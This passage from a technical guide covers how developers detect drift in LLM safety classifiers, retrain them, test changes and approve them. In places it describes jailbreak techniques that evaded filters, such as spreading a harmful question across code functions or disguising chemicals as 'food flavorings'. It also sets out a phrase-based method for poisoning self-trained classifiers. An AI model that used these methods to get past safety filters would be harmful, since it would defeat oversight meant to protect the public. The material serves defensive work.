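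Weighting reduces the effective sample size, which is (sum of weights)²/(sum of squared weights). If long prompts grow from 10% to 50% of traffic, each long example gets a weight of 5 and each short one about 0.56, and the effective sample size falls from 300 to 108. An attack method missing from the labelled examples gets no weight, however common it becomes.

The wing-noise test also used the true weights, which a developer wouldn't know. Lou and Luo (2026), in *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction*, note that the usual guarantees assume exact weights, and they derive limits on the error when the weights are estimated. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) points out that an attacker who can change the inputs after seeing the estimate leaves no fixed distribution to estimate.

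### Leong's collapsed weights

Leong tried weighted conformal prediction on the four safety classifiers from the drift experiments. To estimate the weights, Leong trained a simple model to distinguish the embeddings of old and new prompts, then used its odds that a prompt was new as the weight, limited to between 0.1 and 10. For Text-Moderation, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, this model separated the two groups perfectly, so all 300 old examples received the minimum weight of 0.1.

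Equal weights have almost the same effect as no weights, so the correction had stopped working without an error message. The effective sample size was 300 out of 300, which is easy to mistake for a good result. Coverage (the share of prompts whose label set contained the correct label) rose by at most ten percentage points for these three classifiers, and part of that rise came from a detail of the formula. For DeBERTa, whose weights didn't fully collapse, coverage of paraphrased attacks rose from 39.5% to 78.5%.

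Each embedding contained between 768 and 4,096 numbers, and a model with that many inputs can separate a few hundred examples by memorising them. Leong therefore reduced each embedding to 32 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data varies most. On public jailbreaks, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again with 64 numbers, and both sets of weights collapsed with 128. Leong didn't measure the effect on coverage for other kinds of shift.

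These improvements may have little practical value. All the calibration examples were harmless and all the new ones harmful, so the labels had changed as well as the inputs. Weighting changes only *q*, so it can raise coverage only by adding labels to sets. If the classifier rates an attack as probably harmless, any set that includes "harmful" also includes "harmless". The method can therefore send such an attack for review but can't identify it as harmful. Leong also didn't measure how often the sets contained both labels. If most did, the method would send most traffic for review, making the filter useless despite its high coverage.

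A developer who uses this method should count how many weights are at the limits and test the weighting model on prompts it hasn't seen. When Leong randomly split unchanged traffic into two groups, the model assigned 94% of its training prompts to the correct group, but its AUC on unseen prompts was 0.53.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Weighted methods try to correct for a shift in advance, while adaptive ones respond to errors after they happen, as *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) explains. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the error level used to calculate *q* after every labelled item:

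- new level = old level + γ × (target error rate − error)

The error is 1 if the set left out the correct label and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With a 10% target and a step of 0.005, each error lowers the level by 0.0045, which makes later sets larger. Each success raises it by 0.0005, so nine successes cancel one error.

Gibbs and Candès proved that the average error rate approaches the target however the data changes, even if an attacker chooses the data. With these settings, the average error rate over 10,000 labelled items is within 1.8 percentage points of the target. In their tests on stock prices, the method stayed close to its target through the 2008 financial crisis, while a fixed level did not. But the guarantee covers only the long-run average, so errors can still cluster when a new attack appears.

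The larger obstacle for a safety filter is the need for labels. With the same step size, guaranteeing an average miss rate within one percentage point of a 1% target requires about 19,900 labelled harmful prompts. Reviewers on the example service confirm about 43 a day, so collecting them would take more than a year. A step ten times as large would cut the time to about seven weeks but make the threshold less stable.

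Caught attacks are overrepresented among the confirmed prompts. Unless the developer corrects for this, the miss rate estimated from the labels is 7% instead of 20%, and the threshold settles too high. Because labels arrive late, each adjustment may also be based on attacks that people have already stopped using.

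## Retraining on new attacks

When no threshold separates a new attack from harmless prompts, the developer has to retrain the classifier. Retraining requires examples of the attack, correct labels and a schedule. The table lists four ways to get them.

| Method | Training data | Source of labels | When to retrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-training | Live traffic | The classifier itself | Every week |
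| Rapid response | Generated variants of a few confirmed jailbreaks | The confirmed jailbreaks | When somebody finds a new jailbreak |
| AdaptiveGuard | Live prompts unlike the training data | The assumption that such prompts are jailbreaks | After each such prompt |
| Written rules | Generated prompts and answers | The rule behind each example | When the rules change or tests reveal a weakness |

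### Weekly self-training

Piet and colleagues trained their detector on the first month of *JailbreaksOverTime*, which people had labelled, and then updated it without new human labels. Each week, the current detector labelled that week's prompts, and the researchers trained a new detector on these and all the earlier data. For comparison, they also retrained the detector using correct labels for every prompt, which would cost far too much to obtain on a large service.

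At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector that was never retrained missed 4.2% of jailbreaks. Retraining it weekly on its own labels cut this to 0.3%, the same as with human labels. In the last month of data, the self-trained detector still missed only 0.3%, and monthly retraining worked equally well.

Self-training works when attacks change gradually. If the detector catches 95 of 100 prompts that use a modified jailbreak, 95 enter the training data correctly labeled and 5 mislabeled. The next detector learns mainly from the correct labels, so it is better able to catch the next modification.

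A completely new attack reverses these proportions. The self-trained detector caught only 12% of GCG prompts, so the other 88% would enter the training data labeled as harmless. Retraining on them would probably make the detector more confident that such prompts are safe. Piet and colleagues did not test this directly, because they never added GCG prompts to the weekly traffic.

The method also needs enough human-labelled data to start with. With only one week of it, the self-trained detector couldn't reach a false positive rate of 0.1%. The table shows the share of jailbreaks it missed at a rate of 0.3%.

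| Retraining interval | Missed, own labels | Missed, human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| Monthly | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| Every two months | 4.5% | 0.4% |
| Never | 4.5% | 4.5% |

With a full month of labelled data and weekly retraining, the self-trained detector missed 0.2%.

These results probably don't carry over to a real service, where attacks are much rarer. Jailbreaks make up 17% of the dataset, so about 99.5% of the detector's jailbreak labels were correct. On the million-prompt service, only 99 of the 1,099 daily flags are correct at launch. A classifier retrained on its own flags would learn to block more harmless prompts. People or a stronger model would have to check the flags first. At a minute per flag, human review would take about 18 hours a day.

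Self-training can't follow a change in the rules either, since the classifier goes on labelling by the old ones.

### Learning from a few examples

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed that developers accept that some jailbreaks will get through, and concentrate on blocking each new kind quickly. Their best method had four steps:

1. Take one confirmed jailbreak of each kind.
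2. Have a language model summarise how it works and write 1,000 variants for other harmful requests.
3. Fine-tune the classifier on the variants and on ordinary prompts.
4. Reset the threshold so that the classifier refuses as many prompts as before.

They tested this on six kinds of jailbreak and three main models. With one example of each kind, the success rate fell by 99.6% for further attacks and by 93.6% for modified attacks, such as requests in Morse code when the example had used a simpler cipher. Most of the benefit came from the variants. Without them, attacks succeeded 12% of the time, compared with about 1.3% with all 1,000 variants.

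A language model can also write text patterns that match the known attacks. These patterns cut the success rate of the original kinds of attack more than fifteenfold, but did much worse on modified ones.

Peng and colleagues assumed that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, which is often the hardest part. They also measured refusals on ordinary prompts from the same collection as those used in training, so refusals could rise more on other traffic. They say rapid response may be inadequate where a single answer can do substantial harm. It suits misuse that takes many exchanges, because the developer has time to act before the attacker finishes.

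AdaptiveGuard, the system that Yang and colleagues built, doesn't wait for a confirmed jailbreak. It treats a prompt as a likely attack if it is unlike the prompts in the training data. The classifier is a version of GPT-2, a very small language model, which represents each prompt as a list of numbers *f*. Write μ for the average list of a class (safe or unsafe) in the training data, and Σ for the matrix that describes how the numbers vary together. Then:

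- distance from a class = √[(*f* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − μ)]

AdaptiveGuard treats a prompt as unfamiliar if its distance from the nearer class is greater than that of 99% of the training prompts. This distance gives more weight to differences in directions where the training prompts vary little.

In a test on 1,050 jailbreaks of ten kinds and 954 ordinary prompts, it detected 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of its detections were correct. These figures imply that it flagged about 3.5% of the ordinary prompts as unfamiliar. On the example service, that would be 35,000 prompts a day, nearly all of them harmless.

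After each unfamiliar prompt, the system updates itself with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. It reached its best detection rate on 50 other prompts of the same kind after a median of two updates, though the hardest kind took 38. LlamaGuard, updated the same way, needed a median of four. Requests in Base64 or Zulu took longer to learn than role-play templates.

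The updates used only jailbreaks that the system had correctly identified as unfamiliar. In real use, harmless prompts in a new format would also trigger updates, which could teach the classifier to block such prompts. Checking for unfamiliar inputs can also miss some new harms. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), which describes a self-updating filter in production, notes that newly regulated content and misinformation can read like ordinary text and go undetected.

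*GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports an F1 score of 95.8% for a newer self-updating defence that adapts rapidly to unseen attacks. But F1 depends on how common jailbreaks are in the test, so this score doesn't show how well the defence would perform on a service where one prompt in 10,000 is harmful.

### Generating training data from written rules

A developer can also retrain without any examples from live traffic. Sharma and colleagues generated most of their training data from a "constitution", a written list of harmful and harmless topics:

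1. Write the list. For chemical weapons, the harmful topics include purifying restricted chemicals, and the harmless ones include school chemistry.
2. Have a language model that doesn't refuse requests write prompts and answers on each topic. The topic determines the label.
3. Remove any refusals and irrelevant answers.
4. Translate and paraphrase the examples, and disguise them with known jailbreaks.
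5. Train the classifier on the results, together with harmless text collected from contractors.

When the rules change, the developer edits the list and generates new data, as Anthropic did for Fable 5's biology filter. The developer adds new jailbreak techniques at the fourth step, where the software can apply them to every harmful topic.

About 183 people spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking a prototype filter. None of their 113 reports answered all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. But the prototype refused 44% of ordinary traffic, so the test showed little about a filter people could use.

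A later version, trained on the chemical weapons rules, was much more practical. It blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts that used techniques left out of its training, compared with 14% for the main model alone. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. It still had trouble with advanced science, flagging 26% of a set of difficult chemistry questions but 1.5% of an easier set.

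Including the data generated from the harmless topics improved detection of attacks by over 40%, even though the training data already contained other harmless text. Sharma and colleagues set the threshold by the false positive rate, so a classifier that confuses school chemistry with weapons chemistry needs a high threshold to avoid blocking students, and it then misses more attacks. In early experiments, the researchers also reduced false positives by adding topics that the previous version had wrongly blocked, then retraining the classifier.

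Sharma and colleagues warn that poor generated attack examples can make a classifier worse. They recommend checking that each generated jailbreak gets a harmful answer from an unprotected model.

### Poisoned training data

If a classifier trains on live traffic, anyone who sends prompts can add to its training data. *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2021) showed that attackers can poison a model this way without controlling any labels, and that more accurate training methods were more vulnerable. *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2022) examined how attackers can influence the labels a model gives to unlabelled data.

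Suppose an attacker sends thousands of harmless prompts that all contain the same odd phrase. The classifier labels them harmless, and its next version may learn that the phrase is a sign of a harmless prompt. The attacker then adds the phrase to a harmful request. Checking the training labels wouldn't reveal the attack, because they are all correct.

Having people review all the data would remove the reason for self-training. A safer approach is to keep live traffic out of the harmless training data, as Sharma and colleagues did by using contractors. A developer who trains on live traffic can limit the number of prompts from each account and remove near-copies. Developers can also find phrases that have become common in the new harmless data, add them to stored attacks, and check whether the retrained classifier lets more of those attacks through.

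An attacker could exploit rapid response by putting a common harmless phrase in every jailbreak, so that the retrained classifier blocks ordinary users who write it. Adding harmless prompts that contain the same phrase to the training data should prevent this.

### Errors that reinforce themselves

Self-training can also go wrong without an attacker, because each mistaken label becomes a training example for the next version. Piet and colleagues first trained a jailbreak detector on one week of labelled data. At a 1% false positive rate, it missed 2.0% of jailbreaks without retraining, 2.5% with weekly self-training, and 3.7% with self-training every two months.

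Retraining only on the prompts the detector was least certain about also backfired. Piet and colleagues tried this to save computing time, since those prompts seemed most likely to show drift. The detector missed 2.2% of attacks when retrained on the least certain half of the data, compared with 0.2% when retrained on all of it. A classifier is also most likely to mislabel the prompts it is uncertain about.

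Most of these figures come from single runs, and the rate without retraining has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. But *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* describes a related problem in production. Its filter tends to err in one direction on unfamiliar threats, either blocking too much or missing too much, so more self-labelled data wouldn't average out the errors.

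The main defence is to get some labels from elsewhere. The developer can keep the original human-labelled examples in every round of training and have a stronger model label the new ones. Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe on labels from a larger classifier and found that those labels worked about as well as labels from the written rules.

The developer should also compare each version with the first on the same human-labelled test set. A weekly loss of 0.2 percentage points is too small to notice from one version to the next, but it adds up to about 10 points in a year.

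### Forgetting old attacks

Training a classifier on a new attack can change weights it needs to detect old ones. In an earlier example, MTK on Mistral lost most of its ability to detect other jailbreaks after an update for suffix attacks.

Yang and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. Both caught a median of 100% of the new attacks. On ordinary safe and unsafe prompts, the median F1 score was 85% after LoRA and 80% after full fine-tuning.

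The second score may be much worse than it looks. Of the 954 test prompts, 640 were unsafe, so a classifier that blocked every prompt would have an F1 score of 80.3% on the unsafe class. If Yang and colleagues calculated F1 that way, full fine-tuning may have produced a classifier that blocks nearly everything. That would also explain why it caught all the new attacks. The false positive rates after the updates would show whether this happened, but they don't report them.

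In another test, they updated a single classifier on ten kinds of attack in turn, and it caught all the test prompts of each kind. But they describe testing each kind just after updating the classifier on it. To measure forgetting, they would have had to test the first kind again after the tenth update.

Mixing old attacks into each round of training reduces forgetting. Piet and colleagues kept all the earlier data, but doing so on the example service would add 365 million prompts a year. The developer could instead keep every confirmed attack, at most 36,500 a year, and a random sample of the harmless prompts. Sharma and colleagues also recommend regression tests for each type of jailbreak, because a new version can improve on average yet become very vulnerable to one type.

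### Spending a fixed labelling budget

A developer can reduce labeling by requesting labels only after an alarm, as with margin density. Sethi and Kantardzic adapted this method to handle attackers by dividing the input features between two classifiers. Users see only the first classifier's verdicts, so attackers can't learn how the second works by probing the system. An alarm goes off if the two start to disagree more often. In their tests, people had to label less than 6% of the data on average. When attacks are rare, the items the classifiers disagree on are also a good place to look for them.

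Some labelling must always continue, because a rare attack may not set off the alarm. On the example service, once a new attack has raised the false negative rate to 20%, reviewers who judge 2,000 of the second reader's picks a day find about three misses, so collecting 50 misses would take 17 days.

Rapid response can start with the first one. Once reviewers have confirmed a few examples of a technique, generated variants are a much cheaper source of training data than further searching. The reviewers can then move to other work. One reasonable split is:

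- 1,000 prompts from the second reader's group, to find other techniques
- 700 prompts that the retrained classifier would flag but the current one passes, to find new false positives
- 300 prompts drawn at random from all traffic, to keep the harmless training data representative.

The second group shows where retraining has done damage, and each false positive that reviewers find there can go into the next round of training. The developer also has to set aside some labelled prompts for testing and never train on them.

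### When retraining isn't enough

Retraining fails if the classifier's input doesn't contain the information that distinguishes an attack from a harmless prompt. Sethi and Kantardzic describe attackers who learn enough about a classifier to imitate harmless data on every feature it uses. The developer then has to find new features.

Cunningham and colleagues faced a similar problem with the 2025 classifiers. Some attackers scattered a harmful question through the functions of a computer program and had the model reassemble it. Others had the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings" in its answer. A classifier that reads only the answer can't reliably tell such an answer from a recipe, however much training it gets.

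The exchange classifier solved this because its input also includes the prompt. The existing type of prompt classifier worked well in this role without special training. The researchers then reduced the compute the system needed by having a smaller classifier, and later a probe, check all traffic first.

| System | Computing cost compared with the first | Serious jailbreaks per 100,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
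|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 1.87 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.89 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 28% | 0.88 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.51 | 0.050% |

The cost savings are clear, but it is uncertain whether the last system is more robust. Testers found one serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts on it. At the first system's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, but they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Experts outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the third system, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

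The next table gives the usual repair for each cause of drift.

| Cause of drift | Repair | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An update moves all scores by the same amount | Threshold change | The classifier still ranks prompts correctly |
| An update to the main model spoils a probe's ranking | Retraining on the new activations | No threshold can restore the ranking |
| Harmless traffic shifts towards a type that the filter often flags | Retraining with more harmless examples of that type | A higher threshold would miss more attacks |
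| The base rate rises | Small threshold change | Flags are more often correct, so the best threshold is slightly lower (2.96 instead of 3.09 on the example service if harmful prompts double) |
| The rules change | Retraining on data generated from the new rules | Some old labels are now wrong |
| Known attacks change gradually | Regular retraining | The classifier still catches most of the new versions |
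| A new technique scores like harmless prompts but differs from them in the text | Retraining on a few examples and their variants, with a lower threshold in the meantime if that catches enough attacks | The classifier can learn the difference |
| An attack looks harmless in everything the classifier reads | Redesign, so that the classifier also reads the answer, the whole conversation or related requests | The information is missing from its input |

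## Testing and approving a changed filter

Any of these repairs can break something that used to work, so the developer has to test the changed filter (the candidate) before it replaces the current one. The developer starts with stored prompts because those tests take only hours and put no users at risk, then tests on live traffic because stored prompts never quite match what people are sending today.

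### Tests on stored prompts

The changed filter has to block the attack that led to the repair, including versions it has never seen. Testers can generate variants with a language model other than the one that wrote the training data, and people should also try by hand to get the attack working again. In tests by Peng and colleagues, rapid response worked less well against modified attacks, so testing only on close copies would have overstated how well the repair worked.

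The regression set groups old attacks by technique, and each technique needs enough examples to reveal whether the filter has become worse at catching it. Suppose retraining has raised the miss rate on one old technique to 20%. With five stored examples, the retrained filter still blocks all five a third of the time, so the testers miss the problem. With 14 examples, they see at least one miss 95% of the time. They should record the filter's decision as well as the main model's final answer, because the main model may now refuse some old attacks that the filter misses.

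The harmless set needs ordinary prompts from real users and a separate group of difficult ones, such as prompts about university chemistry or debugging security software. Averaging the two groups together would hide a difference like the one Sharma and colleagues found between difficult and easier chemistry questions. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research group GovAI, recommends that developers publish false positive rates on harmless prompts. It also recommends a separate assessment for each major way of offering the model, since a model's safeguards may differ between platforms, as the gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms showed.

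### How many test items are enough

If a filter's true error rate is *p*, the chance that it makes no errors on *n* independent items is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the error rate is below *p*, the developer needs enough items to bring that chance down to 5%:

- *n* ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *p*)

If a candidate filter blocks all 299 attacks in a test of independent attacks, its false negative rate is below 1% at 95% confidence. To show a false positive rate below 0.1% at the same confidence level, it has to pass 2,995 harmless items without flagging any. A developer who wants to allow some errors needs a larger test.

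| Errors in the test | Attacks needed for a false negative rate below 1% | Harmless items needed for a false positive rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 |

The developer has to choose the row before the test begins. Adding items after a failure until the numbers look right gives a bad filter extra chances to pass.

The smallest tests also reject many good filters. A candidate that misses 0.5% of attacks, half the permitted rate, fails the 299-attack test 78% of the time, and one that misses 0.1% fails about a quarter of the time. The filter on the million-prompt service has a false positive rate of 0.1% by design, so it would pass the 2,995-item test only 5% of the time. For such a filter, a large stored set with a slightly looser limit is more useful. If the candidate flags 100 of 100,000 harmless prompts, the 95% upper limit on its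 false positive rate is about 0.12%.

Repeated attempts also weaken the test. If ten candidates each miss 1% of attacks and their errors are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes the 299-attack test. The developer should record how many candidates failed, and someone other than the builder should keep a sealed test set for the final version.

### Why variants of one attack aren't independent

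A language model can write 299 variants of a jailbreak in minutes, but they all rely on the same trick. The classifier will block nearly all of them if it has learned to recognise the trick and let nearly all of them through if it hasn't, so the 299 results are closer to one result than to 299 independent ones.

Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation ρ, which is 0 if variants of a technique succeed or fail independently and 1 if they always do so together. For *n* attacks in groups of *m* variants:

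- effective sample size = *n*/[1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

If a test set contains 300 attacks, made up of ten techniques with 30 variants each, and the correlation ρ between variants of the same technique is 0.5, the effective sample size is about 19. If the candidate filter blocks all 300, the result supports a false negative rate below roughly 14%, whereas 300 independent attacks would support a rate below roughly 1%.

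The variants do support a narrower claim about the generator that wrote them. If testers draw 299 at random from everything the generator might write, and the candidate blocks them all, it probably misses less than 1% of that generator's output. A claim about other techniques depends on how many techniques they test, and few developers have 299. The jailbreaks that Piet and colleagues took from JailbreakChat came from 76 templates. Even if those were independent, blocking every one would only support a claim that the false negative rate is below about 4%.

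That calculation also assumes the stored techniques are a random sample of those attackers will use next. No developer can draw such a sample, because attackers choose their techniques after seeing what the filter blocks. The sample sizes are therefore best used as a minimum that a candidate must meet.

Harmless prompts come in groups too. One customer's software may send thousands of prompts from a single template, so the developer should limit the number from each account.

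### Running the candidate in the shadow of the current filter

In a shadow run, the candidate filter scores live traffic, but only the current filter blocks prompts. Reviewers read the prompts on which the two disagree.

Reviewers who judge every disagreement between the two filters can get a precise count of how many more attacks the candidate catches, which was nearly impossible to get by sampling. The number of attacks that both filters miss is unknown, but it doesn't affect the difference between them. The table shows a day on the example service after a new attack has raised the current filter's false negative rate to 20%, with invented figures for the candidate.

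| | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by both | 79 | 900 |
| Flagged only by the current filter | 1 | 100 |
| Flagged only by the candidate | 19 | 120 |

The current and candidate filters disagree on 240 prompts, which reviewers can judge in four hours at a minute each. The candidate catches 18 more attacks a day and raises 20 more false flags. Scoring the same prompts with both filters is also less noisy than comparing them on separate days. The difference in false flags varies by chance by about 15 with the same prompts and about 45 with different ones. Running the comparison for at least a week includes weekend traffic.

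The attack figures probably make the candidate filter look better than it is. Attackers have had months to look for the current filter's blind spots, but they have had no chance to look for the candidate's because they can't see its verdicts, so its weaknesses will become clear only after release.

The main model never finishes its answers to prompts that the current filter blocks, so a candidate filter that reads answers has too little to score. The developer can have the model answer those prompts on an isolated system, where nobody outside can read the results. When customers don't allow human review of their prompts, software can count how often the two filters disagree on their traffic, but nobody can judge which one is right.

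### Staged release and rollback

After the shadow run, the developer can give the candidate control over 1% of accounts, then 10%, then half, then all of them. On the example service, 1% of accounts send about 10,000 prompts a day, of which one is harmful, so this stage can't measure missed attacks. It can reveal timeouts, broken error messages and other faults that appear only when the candidate's verdicts take effect.

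The developer should split traffic between the two filters by account. If the system assigned each prompt to a filter at random, an attacker could resend a prompt until it reached the weaker one. An attacker with several accounts can still try both filters, so the developer shouldn't leave a release half finished for weeks.

Another option is to run both filters on all traffic and block a prompt if either flags it. With the figures in the table, this catches 99 of the 100 attacks and raises 1,120 false flags, 120 more than the current filter alone. It takes more computing power, but as long as both filters keep running, no attack that the current filter blocks can get through during the candidate's trial.

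With a rollback rule, the developer decides in advance which results will mean returning to the old filter. At the 1% stage, the developer expects about 10 false flags a day. If prompts set off the filter independently, the count would reach a limit of 25 by chance about once in 20,000 days. If the false positive rate had tripled, the count would reach the limit on 84% of days. Real traffic varies more than this calculation assumes, so the developer should also compare the count with that of a similar group of accounts on the old filter. Missing scores and a drop in the block rate on replayed attacks are also reasons to roll back.

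The engineer on duty should be able to roll back to the old filter without asking anyone. Rolling back reopens the gap that the candidate closed, so the plan has to include a temporary block on the new attack. The old filter must also still work. If the main model has changed in the meantime, an old probe with its old threshold may behave quite differently, as Shire and Kim found. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* lists the lack of rollback as a typical weakness of deployed systems and warns of insiders who deliberately block a rollback.

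### Who approves the change

The person who built the candidate filter shouldn't also approve it. Builders know which examples they fixed and tend to test those, and they may be under pressure to close an incident. The survey recommends separation of duties, approval workflows and audit logs to protect against insiders who make unsafe policy changes.

Banks have long faced the same problem with the models they use to estimate risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) uses the term "effective challenge" for critical analysis by objective experts. They need the relevant skills, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made. An approver whom the head of product can quietly overrule lacks that standing. Under the guidance, the rigour of the review matters more than the organisation chart, so a small company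 could use a colleague from another team or an outside tester.

The approver decides on the basis of an evidence file. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps that work well as its outline. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve and against whom, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they are sufficient, plans regular reassessments, and then justifies the conclusion that all this is enough. For a changed filter, the file should contain:

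- the requirement, for example that people without specialist training can't get help with a biological weapon
- the exact versions of the classifier, the threshold, the action and the main model
- the results for each technique and each type of traffic, including those of failed candidates
- known weaknesses that the developer has decided to accept
- the rollback limits and the date of the next assessment.

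The Institute wants outsiders to gather some of the evidence or check the evidence the developer gathered, as US government testers did for Fable 5's new cybersecurity classifier. It also recommends sharing the final justification with third parties so they can criticize it.

### Emergency changes

The fix for a serious jailbreak can't wait for a week-long shadow run. The Federal Reserve's guidance allows for a similar case, in which a bank urgently needs to use a model before validation is complete. The bank should then tell the people affected about the model's limitations and add controls, such as limits on its use or closer monitoring.

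The safest emergency change to a filter is one that can only add blocks. The developer can run a quickly retrained candidate beside the current filter and block whatever either of them flags. A faulty candidate may then annoy users by blocking harmless requests, but it can't let through attacks that the current filter catches unless it overloads the system. Lowering the current filter's blocking threshold also can only add blocks. Replacing the classifier outright is riskier because the new one can miss attacks that the old one caught.

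Anthropic's public log of its safety policy includes non-binding plans from October 2024 for rapidly retraining, validating and testing classifiers against newly discovered attacks (Anthropic, 2026). Under these plans, if a patch isn't ready immediately, the company can change the model's prompting to reinforce its safety rules, and people handle the cases that need judgement.

A full review should follow within days and require the same evidence file as any other change. When the temporary measure reaches its end date, a senior person should either extend it for a fixed period or accept the risk of removing it. The measure shouldn't expire automatically, because that would reopen the gap whenever the permanent repair was late.

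### Changes approved in advance

Some updates come too often to be approved separately. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a developer that adds newly found jailbreaks to its training data and updates its models every 24 hours. Nobody could read a full evidence file every day, so the approver can instead approve a plan that specifies which changes are allowed and which tests each one must pass.

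The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has such a system for medical devices that contain AI. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer submits a plan for future changes with its application for the device. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The table shows the three parts of a plan and how a developer might adapt them to the example service.

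| Part of the plan | Content for a medical device | Example for a safety filter |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes planned | Any threshold between 2.9 and 3.2, and daily retraining on confirmed jailbreaks |
| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them | A fixed way to build training data, the tests on stored prompts, and the pass marks |
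| Impact assessment | Benefits, risks and ways to reduce the risks | For the threshold range at launch, 700 to 1,900 false flags a day and 0.6% to 1.3% of attacks missed |

In the 2024 version of the FDA's guidance, the protocol covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. According to Healthcare Dive, planned changes must be specific enough to verify and must stay within the device's intended use. A similar limit for filters would exclude from routine changes any new rules about what is harmful, a different action after a flag, and any exemption for a group of users. Removing the filters, as a setting did on Anthropic's contractor platforms, should never count as routine.

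Small losses can add up even if each update passes, so the plan should compare every version with both its predecessor and the last version that went through full approval.

The medical comparison has two weaknesses. An outside agency authorises a device manufacturer's plan, while AI developers usually approve their own. Attackers also study a safety filter to find inputs that it gets wrong, which patients don't do with a medical device, so a test protocol that was adequate in January may be too easy to pass in June. A plan for a safety filter therefore needs an expiry date and new test attacks at regular intervals.

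### Safety cases and triggers for reassessment

An error rate doesn't tell the approver whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Clymer and colleagues connect the two with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Theirs concerns people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 who try to cause large-scale harm. It works as follows:

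1. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests.
2. Paid testers try to get answers from the protected model, and the developer records how long each number of answers takes them.
3. The developer adds the time that account bans would cost an attacker.
4. An "uplift model" converts these times into expected harm per year.

Let *r* be the number of harmful answers a person needs, *Q* the number they would ask for per day if the model had no safeguards, and *E*(*r*) the extra time spent getting past the safeguards. Let *a* be the number of attempts per year and *D* the average harm from a successful one. Then:

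- total time = *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)
- expected harm per year = *a* × *D* × the average chance that an attempt succeeds
- uplift = expected harm with the assistant − expected harm without it

Without safeguards, a person who needs 60 answers and gets three a day would take 20 days. If finding a jailbreak adds two days per answer, the project takes 140 days, and most people would presumably give up. If a new technique cuts the search to one hour per answer, searching adds only 7.5 working days, for a total of about 28. The average chance of success rises because more people will persist for 28 days than for 140. The method therefore accounts for the effect of a new jailbreak without an estimate of the false negative rate on live traffic.

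The developer keeps testing after launch and acts before the estimated risk reaches a fixed limit, by repairing the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access to the model. Clymer and colleagues allow one month for this, a figure they call arbitrary. They checked it with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly made all the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the limit, because attackers still needed time for the rest of their work. A month would be far too long for harm that takes only a few days, and they don't resolve that case. They also suggest that developers practise their response before launch.

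The argument rests on several claims, and an event that disproves one of them should trigger a reassessment even if no error rate has changed. This table lists examples of such events.

| Claim in the safety case | Event that undermines it |
|---|---|
| The test requests represent what attackers ask for | An investigation finds misuse of a kind that the set doesn't cover |
| The deployed safeguards are at least as strong as the tested ones | The developer updates the filter or the main model |
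| The testers are more capable than novice attackers | An amateur quickly finds a jailbreak that the testers missed |
| The developer can correct problems within a month | A repair or a practice run takes six weeks |
| The safeguards stay in place | Some traffic turns out to have no filter |

The AI Security Institute recommends regular reassessment as well, which guards against changes that nobody noticed.

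The uplift model depends heavily on expert guesses, such as how many people will attempt an attack and how long they will keep trying. Clymer and colleagues describe it as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and they warn that very cautious assumptions can cause false alarms. The model is probably more reliable for comparing two filters than for estimating total risk, because the estimates for both filters use the same guesses.

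### Which rules apply in December 2026

Few rules deal directly with safety filters. The strictest rules cover medical devices and high-risk uses of AI, and most others are voluntary.

The FDA's guidance isn't binding, but the plans have a legal basis in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which FDA slides describe as in effect. A manufacturer that goes beyond its authorised plan may need a new submission, and the guidance covers when this happens, according to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025). All this applies to a language-model filter only if it is part of a medical device. The agency is still working out its approach to devices that use generative AI. It published a discussion paper in August 2026 (FDA, 2026), which received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

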